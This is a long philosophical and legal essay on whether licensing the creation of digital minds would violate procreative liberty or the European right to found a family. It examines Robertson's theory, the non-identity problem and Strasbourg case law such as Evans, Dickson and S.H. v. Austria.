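# Procreative Liberty, the Right to Found a Family and the Licensing of Digital Mind Creation

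## The objection to licensing and the terms it uses

Some writers on the ethics of artificial intelligence propose that the law should forbid anyone to create a digital mind without a licence. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and has, or may have, interests that matter for its own sake. One objection compares creating such a mind to having a child. Adults may have children without asking the state, and no official examines their income, temperament or plans before they conceive. According to the objection, if creating a digital mind is another way of bringing a new individual into the world, then requiring a licence for it violates the right that protects parents, which is the right to procreate or, in European human rights law, to found a family.

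The objection is persuasive largely because people think a state that licensed births would be a tyranny. That may be true and still have no bearing on a company that wants to run ten million minds in a data centre. Whether it does depends on what the proposals would forbid and what kind of right they would conflict with.

### Digital minds, brain emulations and copies

The definition would cover a chatbot that had feelings or preferences of its own that mattered morally. It would also cover a brain emulation, a digital mind made by copying the working structure of a particular brain into software. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, define digital minds more narrowly, as computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience. That excludes systems with morally important preferences but no experience, if such systems are possible. The 67 researchers, forecasters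 and other specialists who answered their survey thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to support experience in principle, but expected the first digital mind to come from machine learning.

Digital minds, unlike people, can also be copied. A copy is a second running instance of an existing digital mind, alike at the moment of copying and separate afterwards. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, other things being equal. They place a duty to consider an AI's welfare on both its original developer and whoever causes a particular instance to exist. On that view, the creator of a digital mind (the person, company or digital mind that brings it into existence) may only have started a program that other people wrote.

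Researchers dispute whether any present AI system has interests at all. Bostrom and Shulman observe that many popular accounts of consciousness and moral status are compatible with some existing systems having a little of both. In Caviola and Saad's early 2025 survey, the median participant gave a 4.5% chance that a digital mind with roughly a human's capacity for welfare or more would exist by 2025, 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important, so these estimates may be too high.

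### What the proposals ask for

Bostrom and Shulman write that AI reproduction "must be regulated", mainly because firms and states that create minds for profit or power may lack the parental instincts and sympathies that protect most human children. Rules must therefore prevent the creation of minds that would not have adequately good lives, whether because of bad treatment or because of how the minds are built. They also give political reasons. Once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of voters. A universal basic income faces the same difficulty, since AI claimants could multiply quickly, while human births would strain it only in the very long run. Bostrom and Shulman put all their propositions forward "very tentatively", and this one states the purpose of the rules but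 not their form, so quotas, inspections and licences would all fit it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the decisions that very fast AI progress would force on governments, suggests that society could set minimum design standards for the minds it allows to exist. A sentient digital mind would have to be able to express its interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say when it wants to leave its circumstances. The paper also floats a ban on simulating any living person without that person's consent. It argues for acting early partly because people are unlikely to agree on which systems are conscious, so regulation arguably should not wait until they do.

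The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, goes further in one respect. One of the 33 principles of its *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* says that AI systems should not be granted legal personhood and "should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". A critical forum post, *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, treats this as a call not to build sentient AI, on the ground that anything sentient would deserve personhood. That inference is too quick, because most people think that a dog is sentient and that cruelty to it is wrong, but few think it should be a legal person. The principle can be read more narrowly, as excluding minds with something like a human's standing and permitting minds with less. The declaration is not binding under either reading.

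Only one of these writers proposes a licence by name. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) calls a system a "sentience candidate" when the evidence for a realistic possibility that it can feel is too strong for policymakers to ignore responsibly and rich enough to guide precautions. He proposes a licensing scheme for companies that try to create artificial sentience candidates, and for companies whose work carries even a small risk of creating one by accident. To get a licence, a company would have to sign up to a code of good practice that includes transparency norms and, where no code exists, help pay for writing one. Birch proposes the same kind of condition for companies that want to farm insects or other animals for which no welfare rules yet exist. He also argues that regulation of sentient AI should go beyond the risks of current technology to cover credible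 future ones. He offers each measure as a proposal for citizens' panels or similar bodies to debate. Some of his critics think the scheme would have nothing to license. Lori Marino's reply to Birch's (2025) *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, published in the journal *Animal Sentience* in 2026, is titled "AI is not the kind of thing that can ever be sentient".

In *Artificial Suffering*, Thomas Metzinger (2021) argues for a global ban until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness, or that indirectly and knowingly risks it. He argues that nobody should risk adding to the total of suffering without very good reasons, that the suffering of conscious machines could be vast and irreversible, and that nobody can calculate the risk without a good theory of consciousness or of suffering. He couples the ban with a duty to fund research on those questions, the results of which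 could end the moratorium early, extend it beyond 2050 or replace it with finer rules. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that his case rests on a category error, and attributes to him the claim that conscious artefacts would bring about an explosion of suffering. Metzinger's own claim is more guarded. He says there is a risk of this, and that nobody is entitled to run it. Caviola and Saad found opinion on a shorter moratorium, to 2040, divided and leaning slightly in favour. They knew of no government that had a plan for digital minds.

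### Licences for creators, designs and facilities

A licence is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. It can apply to different things. A driving licence applies to a person, and an aviation authority's approval of a new aircraft applies to a design, which the manufacturer may then build many times. A nuclear site licence applies to a place and the way its operator runs it.

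Birch's scheme would license the creator. The standards in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concern design, and a regulator could turn them into a licence by requiring approval of each type of mind before anyone runs it. None of these writers explicitly proposes licensing the facility. Bostrom and Shulman come closest, arguing that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers.

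Each kind of licence addresses a different worry. Approving designs could keep out minds that are miserable because of how they are built, but it would not prevent the mass production of voters, since one approved design could be copied a billion times. Limiting numbers would require permission for each instance or batch. Approving creators would screen out reckless firms, and it is also the kind of licensing most like requiring a licence to become a parent. A rule about facilities would restrict only where and how minds are created, leaving individuals to decide whether to create them.

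### Permission beforehand and liability afterwards

Licensing is a form of prior restraint, a rule that stops an act before it happens. American lawyers use the phrase mainly for advance control of speech, but the idea applies to other acts too. The main alternative is liability, under which the act is lawful but anyone who does harm by it pays damages or faces prosecution afterwards. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* includes both approaches, with safety tests for chatbots before release and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain egregious harms.

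The law regulates parents almost entirely through liability. A court can remove a neglected child or imprison a violent father, but only once there is a child and some evidence of harm or danger. Licensing and liability burden different people. Under licensing, harmless applicants wait, pay and are sometimes wrongly refused, and an official's prejudice can decide who goes ahead. Liability leaves harmless people alone, but the victims of others suffer until a court intervenes. Suspicion of prior restraint therefore makes most sense where people can see the harm, victims can complain, and money or rescue can put matters right.

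Digital minds fit those conditions badly. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could create, imprison, mistreat and delete them unseen, all inside one computer. Deleting a mind would also remove the main witness to its mistreatment. But the remedy they suggest here is some counterpart to child protection services, which act after birth. Hidden cruelty is therefore a reason for inspection. A licence would help mainly by giving inspectors a list of places to look, which a duty to register would also provide.

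The argument for requiring permission beforehand is stronger where the harm cannot be repaired later. Rescue does not help a mind whose design makes it wretched, and a state cannot simply delete a million surplus voters, because by then they are individuals with interests. Bostrom and Shulman mention a remedy after the fact, limiting the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, but it would restrict the copies rather than whoever made them.

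### What kind of right the objection needs

A right has a scope, which is the set of acts it covers, and a strength, which is how good a reason anyone needs to restrict those acts. Freedom of speech does not cover perjury, so a law against perjury needs no special justification. It does cover a noisy demonstration, but the police may still move the demonstrators away from a hospital at night if they have a good enough reason.

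The objection to licensing depends on a right that is both broad enough to cover the creation of digital minds and strong enough to rule out a licence. It is easy to establish breadth and strength separately and overlook that the same right must have both. The case of forced sterilisation shows how strong the right is, while a phrase like "bringing new life into the world" makes it broad, since the phrase could cover almost anything. But a right can be nearly absolute over a person's own body and weak or absent beyond it.

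The objection also requires a particular kind of right. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, writing in the 1910s, distinguished a liberty from a claim. Someone has a liberty to do a thing if they have no duty not to do it, and a claim if somebody else owes them a duty. A chess player is at liberty to take the opponent's queen, but the opponent has no duty to leave the queen where it stands. If having children were only a liberty, parents would do no wrong by conceiving, but the state would be free to end that liberty by passing a licensing law. The objector must therefore establish a claim against interference, meaning that the state has a duty not to interfere. The objection doesn't require a claim to assistance, such as publicly funded fertility treatment or free computers for creating digital minds.

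Finally, the right may be moral or legal. A moral right, if there is one, holds whatever the law provides, while a legal right depends on a text and how courts apply it. Article 12 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to found a family together with the right to marry. The United States Constitution does not mention procreation, so protection there depends on how judges have interpreted it. The legal form of the objection is that a court would strike down a licensing law. The moral form is that legislators should not pass one even if the courts would let them. Support for one form is only weak support for the other, because courts can protect a practice for historical reasons and are not bound by philosophical arguments.

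### The four premises

Set out as an argument, the objection runs as follows.

1. There is a right to procreate that resists prior permission.
2. Creating a digital mind falls within that right.
3. The creator is a rights-holder, meaning a being or body whose right it is.
4. The case for licensing is too weak to override the right.

Therefore a licence to create digital minds would violate the creator's right to procreate.

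The objection needs all of its premises to be true, so a defender of licensing has to refute only one. Doing so would not show that licensing is wise, since a law can be unwise without violating any rights. A creator could also still appeal to free speech or scientific freedom.

The word "resists" in the first premise leaves room for exceptions. The legal scholar John Robertson, the premise's best-known defender, argued for a presumption against state interference in decisions about having children, which can be overridden. The second premise may hold in some cases and not others. A woman who wants to run a copy of her own emulation has at least something in common with a would-be parent. Caviola and Saad's participants split over whether creators would make digital minds deliberately or as by-products of other work, and a firm that made one by accident would have little basis for saying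 it was founding a family.

The third premise looks weakest against the most concrete proposals. The survey's participants widely expected companies to be the main creators in the first decade, and Birch would license companies. Even a strong right would not limit his scheme if only human beings held it. Digital minds that wish to copy themselves are a harder case, and Bostrom and Shulman think freedom of reproduction would need adapting for them.

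Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what "licensing" means, because the word covers rules that differ greatly in how much they burden people. Signing a code of practice is a small burden, while a global ban until 2050 is a heavy one, even if it ends early. Someone could consistently hold that the right to procreate rules out requiring a permit for each copy a person makes of herself, but not requiring approval of designs.

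## Robertson's theory of procreative liberty

Robertson, who taught law at the University of Texas, defended the first premise in *Children of Choice* (1994). By then, clinics had been producing children by IVF for sixteen years, and American lawyers were arguing over surrogate mothers, frozen embryos and genetic screening. To settle all these disputes with a single principle, Robertson proposed procreative liberty, the freedom to have children or to avoid having them. He was writing about human children, but his principle extends well beyond sex and natural conception, as it must to support the claim that licensing digital minds violates a right to procreate.

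### The definition and the argument behind it

Robertson defines procreative liberty as the freedom to reproduce or not "in the genetic sense". On this definition, a sperm donor reproduces but a man who raises another man's child does not. According to Rao's (1995) review of *Children of Choice*, Robertson then widens the term to include gestation, because he regards pregnancy as a central experience for women that deserves the same respect. A woman who carries a child from a donated egg therefore exercises the liberty too. The genetic definition does not require this addition, so his theory depended from the start on the meaning of the experience as well as on genes.

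The right is negative, so the state need not pay for anyone's treatment or find them a donor. Robertson (2003), in *Procreative Liberty in the Era of Genomics*, adds that it is a claim as well as a liberty, which is the kind of right the objection to licensing needs, and that it holds against private persons as well as the state. Emily Jackson, a British legal scholar, counters that people with too few options are not autonomous, so respect for autonomy may require the state to provide services. O'Donovan (2018), in *Pushing the boundaries*, an article on womb transplants, weighs this view against the limits of a public health budget and concludes that reproductive rights in English law are rights to non-interference. The objection to licensing does not depend on a right to assistance, so this dispute does not affect it.

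Robertson argues that whether people have children is central to their identity and to what they think their lives mean. When the state decides for them, it either forces an all-encompassing experience on people who did not choose it or withholds it from people who did. He holds that this denies people respect and dignity "at the most basic level". He concludes that the freedom to decide whether to have children is a moral right, which nobody may limit without a very good reason. Infertile couples want children for the same reasons as fertile ones, so he thinks they should have the same protection. Just as a blind person's right to receive information covers books in Braille, he argues, the right to have children should cover conception in a laboratory.

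Much depends on the step from the importance of having children to a right to have them. Importance alone cannot explain why a permit for parenthood would be worse than a permit for surgery. Religion, work and art also shape people's identities, yet a state that licenses surgeons does not wrong those for whom surgery is a calling. Part of the explanation is that a state can prevent ordinary conception only by interfering with people's bodies, through control of sex, contraception or pregnancy. But this explanation is much weaker in a fertility clinic, and it does not apply to creating digital minds in a data centre. Hurley (2014), reviewing *Children of Choice* for a Catholic journal, complains that Robertson values control over reproduction instead of reproduction itself. If Hurley is right, it is hard to see why the theory should protect control over having children but not control over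 other things that matter as much.

### The presumption in favour of the parent

Robertson gives procreative liberty "presumptive primacy". When a reproductive choice conflicts with another concern, the choice prevails unless its opponents show that it would do "substantial harm to the tangible interests of others". In the constitutional version of the theory, the state must show severe harm. Limiting the test to "tangible" interests excludes many concerns. For example, in *Procreative Liberty and Harm to Offspring in Assisted Reproduction*, Robertson (2004) denies that a community's wish for a certain moral tone could justify restricting choices that are clearly reproductive.

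Robertson (2008) points out in *Assisting Reproduction, Choosing Genes, and the Scope of Reproductive Freedom* that arguments about rights often confuse infringing a right with violating it. A law infringes a right if it restricts a protected choice, but violates the right only if the reasons for the law are too weak. Some rules do not infringe the right, such as a rule that clinics must tell patients about risks. The same would seem to be true of a law requiring the creators of digital minds to read a summary of the evidence on machine sentience.

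Robertson wrote in 2003 that severe overpopulation might also override the presumption and justify limits on how many children people have, though a government would first need to know much more about the circumstances and the alternatives. Bostrom and Shulman's worry about mass-produced voters is also about numbers. The harm would fall on existing citizens with tangible interests, so it counts fully under Robertson's rule.

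When the worry is about the digital minds themselves, who bears the burden of proof could settle the matter, because the evidence about machine sentience is so poor. Birch's licence is a precaution against a harm that nobody has yet proved, and Robertson saw problems with invoking the precautionary principle against new technologies. If nobody can prove that a proposed system would suffer, its creator may proceed under Robertson's rule but must first meet conditions under Birch's. Putting the burden on the state makes sense for human parents, because there is a very long record of how children's lives go and most people are glad to have been born. Digital minds have no such record, so anyone who applies Robertson's presumption to them would have to defend it on other grounds.

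### Surrogates, chosen traits and clones

The genetic definition gives odd results when several people collaborate to produce a child. Robertson noted in 2003 that a man whose wife conceives with donated sperm is not, strictly speaking, reproducing, although his wife and the donor are. When a surrogate carries an embryo made from a couple's egg and sperm, the couple reproduce and she does not. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier decision to protect gestation. In 2008 he wrote that lawmakers would have to face the question of whether the right includes gestation. If it does, a woman who needs a donated egg can claim its protection, and a ban on paying egg donors would, in his view, violate it. Rao objects that Robertson is really protecting freedom of contract in a market for the means of producing children.

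According to *Privatizing procreative liberty in the shadow of eugenics* (Fox, 2018), the most controversial use of the theory was to defend parents who select their children's traits before birth. Robertson's test was whether a technique "determines if the parents will proceed to have the child" (University of Virginia School of Law, *Custom-made Kids Likely in the Future, Robertson Predicts*). One of his examples passes easily. An Orthodox Jewish couple needed donated sperm and wanted to keep this secret. The husband was a Cohen, a member of the hereditary priesthood, and a donor's son could not truthfully have recited, at his bar mitzvah, the passages reserved for a Cohen. The couple would have a child only if they could be sure of a girl, and the Israeli health authorities let them select female embryos. Couples who merely prefer a girl and would have a child anyway fail the test. Parents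 who want to engineer a longer life for their child would probably fail too, because Robertson thought that a long lifespan has no necessary connection with successful reproduction.

One weakness of the test is that it depends on what parents say they would otherwise have done, which no official can check. A parent who deliberately makes a child less capable than it might have been can claim that they would not have had the child any other way. Robertson called this the "Bladerunner Problem", after the film in which artificial humans seek a normal lifespan, and expected very few legitimate cases of it among human parents. It could be the usual case for digital minds, since a firm that wants an obedient worker may well create no worker at all if it cannot make one that obeys.

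Robertson defended cloning only for a small group of people. If a man produces no sperm, doctors might one day put the nucleus of one of his cells into his wife's egg, and she would carry the child. Nearly all of the child's DNA would come from him, and the small amount outside the nucleus would come from her. Robertson thought there was a plausible case for protecting this under the Constitution. He did not extend the protection to fertile people who would simply prefer a clone. Nor did he think that people who clone someone else are reproducing, since the genes are not theirs. By 2008 he had a general rule that a "core" reproductive interest must be at stake, so merely using reproductive technology, such as altering genes "on a lark", would not qualify.

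*Children of Choice* also limits the liberty to actions meant to produce "healthy, normal children for rearing". Hurley finds the limit arbitrary because Robertson has no account of human nature that could define "healthy" or "normal", so the line would follow public opinion, which the right is supposed to protect against. Hurley has a point about those two words, but Robertson gives a better defense of the rearing requirement. In 2004 he wrote that people who conceive with no plan for the child's upbringing may not be exercising the right, because they are not seeking what people usually want from reproduction, which is to pass on their genes and to have the experience of rearing children and the companionship they bring. He gave the example of a man who knowingly donates HIV-infected sperm. The donor will not raise the children, so he is not exercising procreative liberty, and a much weaker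 reason would justify stopping him.

This is hard to reconcile with the previous year's article, which says that rearing is not essential in every case. At the least, someone can reproduce without exercising procreative liberty. That matters for digital minds because many creators would not intend to raise anyone.

### Parents without a genetic tie

If raising the child matters so much, a genetic definition looks arbitrary, since adoptive parents also want the company of children and build their lives around them. In an article quoted in Hall's *Reconceiving Reproduction* (2023), Robertson himself said that child-rearing deserves respect whether or not the person doing it provided the genes or bore the child. He conceded that rearing is not strictly reproduction, but wanted the freedom to take it on to count as part of the freedom to procreate. In *Children of Choice* he wrote of protecting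 "bearing, begetting or parenting children", and Hall observes that the "or" makes any one of the three enough.

One defence of the genetic limit is that people have a special desire for genetic descendants. Robertson wrote of a basic biological drive to have a related family. *I am Your Mother and Your Father!*, a paper on reproduction by one person alone, quotes a similar claim from the 1984 Warnock Report, which shaped British fertility law. The claim is that adoption cannot satisfy the urge to perpetuate one's genes. Some people do feel this, but others want just as strongly to bring up a child, and the theory needs a reason to protect only the first desire.

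Hall's own answer is better. She defines reproduction as begetting and bearing a child, a process that ends at birth, and treats rearing as something that usually follows. Adoption is clearly not reproduction, however much it matters to adopters. Her example is a single infertile man who uses a donated egg, donated sperm and a surrogate. He may have a right to found a family, but he has not reproduced and cannot appeal to a right to reproduce. Hall leaves open how strong a right to found a family would be.

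The objection to licensing is weak on either view. If the right requires a genetic or gestational link, the creators of digital minds cannot claim it. If an intention to rear is enough, a person who wants to bring up a digital child is in much the same position as an adoptive parent, and the law requires adoptive parents to get approval in advance. The comparison is imperfect, since an adopted child already exists and somebody must decide who will look after it. Still, it means that a right based on rearing does not automatically exclude prior permission.

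### Harm and the non-identity problem

The obvious reason to restrict procreation is harm to the child. Robertson replies with the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Parfit's example, a woman conceives a child who will have a withered arm, although she could have had a healthy child by waiting a month. Most people think she did something wrong, but her child cannot easily say that she harmed him. Harming people normally means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If she had waited, a different child would have been born and he would never have existed.

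Robertson uses this reasoning to defend assisted reproduction. If IVF or cloning raises the risk of birth defects, the children who have those defects could not have existed without the technique, so it has not harmed them if their lives are worth living. The same goes for children raised by incompetent parents.

Robertson recognises exceptions. A woman who takes drugs during pregnancy harms her child, because she could have had the same child without taking them. He also mentions a case, which he credits to the philosopher Melinda Roberts, in which someone makes several clones at once. Even if all their lives are acceptable, each could have had a better life had there been fewer clones.

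Both exceptions would apply to digital minds. A creator who isolates a mind that is already running harms that mind in the ordinary way. If someone starts a thousand copies on hardware that can run only a hundred well, the hundred that would have been started anyway are worse off. It is much less clear when a change of design produces a different individual. A different egg or sperm makes a different child, but there is no agreed test for whether retraining a digital mind changes it or replaces it.

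### Replies and the licences they could support

One reply is that some lives are not worth living, so creating them does harm after all. Robertson accepts this only for lives in which every moment after birth is excruciating, and he says the duty would then be to end the child's life. He thinks neither abusive parents nor a genetic disease is likely to make a life that bad. Other writers set a higher standard, holding that parents wrong a child by creating it if it will not have a minimally decent life. Such cases are rare among human beings on either standard, and screening every parent to prevent them would be disproportionate.

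Nobody knows how rare miserable digital minds would be, and a single flawed design could produce any number of them. This reply therefore supports approval of designs before anyone runs them. It gives less reason to examine creators, because a kind and careful person could still build a miserable mind by mistake.

A different reply is that parents can wrong a child without making it worse off. Seana Shiffrin imagines a rich man who drops gold cubes from an aeroplane as gifts to strangers and breaks one man's arm. The injured man may be better off on balance, but he never agreed to the injury. Life similarly comes with serious injuries that nobody agreed to. Shiffrin uses the argument to defend children's lawsuits against those responsible for their birth. Such lawsuits are a form of liability, so the argument gives little direct support to licensing. Dillard (2010) argues in *Future Children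 as Property* that a broad right to procreate has increased parents' autonomy at the expense of their children's.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka describes a case closer to what companies might do. A couple who had not planned to have a child agree to conceive one and sell it into slavery. They have plainly wronged the child, even if its life is worth living. Robertson described his own position as very close to Kavka's view that slaves may have children who will themselves be slaves. That case differs clearly from the couple's, because the enslaved parents want a family and cannot change the conditions their child will face, while the couple create the child for the sake of those conditions. A company that makes minds in order to own their labour is like the couple. A law against owning digital minds would deal with most of this without any licence. Prior permission becomes necessary when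 the servitude is part of the design, as with a mind that cannot want to leave.

Parfit's own answer was that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. If the same number of people will exist either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived instead. So the woman should wait a month, even though waiting would not benefit anyone who would otherwise exist. Robertson considers versions of this principle but gives it little weight in most disputes about assisted reproduction, because it applies only if the parents could have had a different, healthier child. It does not apply to a couple who can have only this child or who would otherwise have none.

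Creators of digital minds would seldom have that excuse, because a developer can usually revise a design before running it without losing fertile years. Parfit's principle therefore fits them better than it fits most parents, and it supports minimum design standards like those suggested in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. However, the principle only covers choices between populations of the same size. If better designs cost more and firms therefore create fewer minds, it no longer applies, and philosophers disagree about how to compare populations of different sizes.

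The non-identity problem also weakens the case for the main alternative to licensing, which is liability after the fact. If creating a mind with a poor but tolerable life harms nobody, there is no victim on whose behalf anyone could sue or prosecute. Most American courts have faced this difficulty in "wrongful life" cases, in which a disabled child claims that a doctor's negligence allowed the birth, and have refused the claims. The supreme courts of California, New Jersey and Washington have let children recover the special costs of their condition but not general damages, and Robertson reads those decisions mainly as a way to make the negligent party pay. An objector who uses the non-identity problem against licensing cannot then recommend liability for the same harm. Impersonal reasons can justify a rule set in advance, because such a rule does not need a victim.

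### What the theory implies for digital minds

Taken literally, Robertson's theory does not cover digital minds, because nobody passes on genes to them or gestates them. A brain emulation may preserve far more of a person than a child would, including memories and character, but it is not genetic reproduction. On this reading the second premise of the objection is false, so a licensing law would not have to meet the test of substantial harm, though legislators would still need sensible reasons for it.

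The literal reading is in some tension with Robertson's arguments. He included gestation in procreative liberty because of its meaning to women, and he used the example of Braille to argue that the method should not matter when the interest is the same. A defender of the literal reading can answer that pregnancy with a donated egg and conception in a laboratory both lead to a human child, while a digital mind is a different result. But this difference does not show that a digital mind could never matter to someone in the same way.

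Robertson rejected any reading of his theory broad enough to protect every act of creation that is central to the creator's identity. Such a reading would protect a founder whose life's work is to fill a data centre with minds. In 2008 he wrote that a protected choice must have a plausible connection with how society understands reproduction and why society values it, and he denied that being able to use a technology implies a right to use it.

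A reading that follows Robertson's reasons falls between these two. Suppose that a woman who cannot have children wants to create a digital mind that starts out like an infant and raise it until it can live independently. She wants a child for the reasons Robertson gives, she intends to rear it, and she would not become a parent without the technology. She would seem to pass his tests. The tests would exclude a firm that creates workers, a laboratory that produces a mind by accident and probably also a person who copies herself to get more done. By analogy with cloning, they might exclude a fertile person who simply prefers a digital child. The right would then protect a few creators and leave most open to ordinary regulation.

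The state would have to show substantial harm before it could refuse the woman in the example, and the non-identity problem would defeat some of its arguments, but she might still need permission. In 2004 Robertson considered fertility procedures whose children might impose greater costs on other people than society accepts from other groups of parents. He suggested that, instead of banning such a procedure, the state could restrict it to people who commit to rearing the child and have insurance or enough money for the extra costs. Somebody would have to check this before treatment began, so the restriction would in practice be a licence.

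## The European right to found a family and to respect for private life

Robertson's theory does not bind courts, so an objector in Europe who wanted judges to strike down a licensing law would have to rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. Anyone who believes that one of these states has violated the Convention can apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, normally after trying the national courts. The Court has decided almost all its cases on assisted reproduction, meaning conception by medical means such as donor insemination or IVF, under Article 8, which protects private and family life, although Article 12, on the right to marry and found a family, sounds closer to the objection.

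### What Article 12 protects

Article 12 gives "men and women of marriageable age" a "right to marry and to found a family", "according to the national laws" governing that right. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 12 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), prepared by the Court's registry, summarises how the judges have interpreted these words but does not bind them.

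Article 12 has been read narrowly. The right to found a family exists only within marriage, and even for a married couple it does not as such create a right to procreate or to have grandchildren. In 1968 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined applications before the Court did, called the right absolute, so a state may not abolish it. But the Commission denied that a person must always have an actual possibility of procreating.

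The rules on adoption are more promising for someone who wants to raise a digital child, because they show that a family need not be genetically related. Article 12 does not give anyone a right to adopt, but the Commission accepted in 1981 that a couple can found a family by adopting a child under national law. In 2007, however, the Court held that an unmarried couple could not use Article 12 to claim a form of adoption that their country's law did not provide for. By the same reasoning, Article 12 would not oblige a state to treat a digital mind as anybody's child if the state's own law did not.

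The words "men and women" in Article 12 are a further obstacle. Other substantive articles of the Convention protect "everyone", and the Court concluded in 2010 that the drafters chose the different wording deliberately. It held that Article 12 did not oblige states to let same-sex couples marry. The Court also regards the Convention as a "living instrument" whose meaning can change, and in 2002 it gave up a purely biological reading of "man" and "woman" so that a transgender woman could marry a man. An objector could hope for a similar change in the meaning of "family". But the Court justified the 2002 ruling by major social changes in marriage and dramatic advances in medicine, and attitudes to digital minds have not changed comparably.

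### The "very essence" test and the necessity test

Article 8(2) lists the permitted aims for interfering with private and family life, such as protecting health, morals and the rights of others. An interference must be in accordance with the law, pursue one of those aims and be "necessary in a democratic society". To meet the last condition, the state must give relevant and sufficient reasons and strike a fair balance between the competing interests, which lawyers call proportionality.

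Article 12, unlike Article 8, does not list grounds for restricting the right it protects. The European Court of Human Rights explains in its guide that it therefore asks whether a restriction on marrying or founding a family was arbitrary or disproportionate, rather than whether it was necessary. In doing so, it allows for the state's margin of appreciation, the latitude national authorities have to restrict a right. A restriction must have a legitimate purpose and must not impair the "very essence" of the right. Swiss law once barred people divorced for adultery from remarrying for one to three years. The Court found in 1987 that this affected the very essence of the right to marry, although the bar was temporary.

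The essence test allows a great deal of regulation under Article 12, including some requirements of prior authorisation for marriage, provided that people can still exercise the right. The lack of listed exceptions therefore does not necessarily make Article 12 the stronger right. The test would seriously obstruct only a rule that excluded people altogether or for a very long time. Metzinger's proposed ban until 2050 would outlast many people's chance to raise a child, so its length would count against it if Article 12 covered digital minds at all.

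An objector also cannot fall back on Article 12 if an Article 8 claim fails. In *Boso v. Italy* (2002), a man complained that his wife had ended her pregnancy against his wishes. The Court said that an interference with family life that Article 8 permits cannot also violate Article 12. The outcome of a challenge to licensing would therefore probably depend on Article 8.

### How assisted reproduction came under Article 8

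Draghici (2024), in *Conclusions*, the closing chapter of a book on procreative rights in international law, lists the rights that people have successfully asserted before international courts, mostly in Strasbourg. Article 8 now covers the decision whether to become a genetic parent and a couple's choice to conceive with medical help. In an earlier chapter, *Reproductive Technologies, Bioethics and the Rise of New Human Rights Claims*, Draghici notes that the Court has partly separated these rights from marriage by relying on Article 8 instead of Article 12. Single people benefit too, because everyone has a private life. The Court tends to mention "private life" when the applicant is alone and "private and family life" when a couple applies, but the wording does not seem to affect the result.

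The move gave the right a much wider scope and made it easier to restrict. Five judgments show how the Court decides whether a restriction is acceptable. Four of them come from the Grand Chamber, the panel of seventeen judges that hears the most important cases. The facts and reasons given here for four of the five judgments come from the European Court of Human Rights' *Reproductive rights* (2023), a factsheet that also does not bind the Court.

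*Evans v. United Kingdom* (2007) concerned a woman with ovarian cancer. Before surgeons removed her ovaries, she and her partner created six embryos by IVF, which a clinic stored. When the couple separated, he withdrew his consent because he did not want to be the genetic parent of her child. British law then required the clinic to destroy the embryos, which were her last chance of having a genetic child. The Grand Chamber found no violation of Article 8, by thirteen votes to four. It reasoned that European states had no common approach to the question, that the rules were clear and she had known about them, and that they struck a fair balance between her wishes and his.

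In *Dickson v. United Kingdom*, decided in the same year, the Grand Chamber ruled for the applicants by twelve votes to five. A man serving at least fifteen years for murder wanted a child with his wife, who was born in 1958 and was unlikely to conceive after his release. The government allowed prisoners to use artificial insemination only in "exceptional circumstances" and refused the couple's request. The Court objected that the policy set the threshold so high that officials never really weighed the couple's interests against the public's. It found a violation of Article 8 and saw no need to examine Article 12 separately.

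*S.H. and Others v. Austria* (2011), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, is the leading case on outright bans. Two married couples could have a child genetically related to one of them only by IVF with donated sperm or donated eggs. Austrian law forbade egg donation and the use of donor sperm in IVF, although it allowed donor sperm for insemination inside the body. A smaller chamber ruled for both couples in 2010, but the Grand Chamber reversed by thirteen votes to four, holding that Austria had not exceeded its margin of appreciation. The Court noted that the Austrian parliament had tried to avoid splitting motherhood between a genetic mother and the woman who gives birth, had allowed other forms of IVF, and had left couples free to seek treatment abroad.

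A year later, in *Costa and Pavan v. Italy* (2012), a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of the right to respect for private and family life. The applicants were healthy carriers of cystic fibrosis who wanted doctors to screen their embryos for the disease before implantation. Italy forbade the screening but let a woman end a pregnancy if the foetus had the same disease. The Court held that this inconsistency made the interference with the couple's rights disproportionate. It also distinguished the case from *S.H.* because the couple used their own eggs and sperm.

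*Parrillo v. Italy* (2015) concerned a woman who wanted to donate embryos to research, not to become a parent. The embryos were left over from IVF, her partner had died, and Italian law prohibited the donation. The Grand Chamber agreed that Article 8 applied, because the embryos contained her genetic material and so formed part of her identity. But it found no violation, by sixteen votes to one according to Symons (*European court strikes down challenge to embryo law*). It reasoned that European states disagreed about the question, the Italian parliament had debated it at length, and nothing showed that her partner would have wanted the donation.

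### What *S.H.* lets states do

*S.H.* is the closest precedent for a law on digital minds because it concerned a new technique that the public distrusted and the legislature regulated before its consequences were known. Each side can use the case to support different points.

The objector's best support is the Grand Chamber's statement that moral concerns and questions of social acceptability deserve to be taken seriously but "are not in themselves sufficient reasons for a complete ban" on a technique such as egg donation. If Article 8 applied, a parliament that banned digital minds only because voters found them unnatural would have difficulty defending the ban. The statement is less of a problem for the actual proposals, because none of them relies on moral unease alone. Metzinger and Birch appeal to the suffering of the minds themselves, and Bostrom and Shulman add a threat to democratic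 voting.

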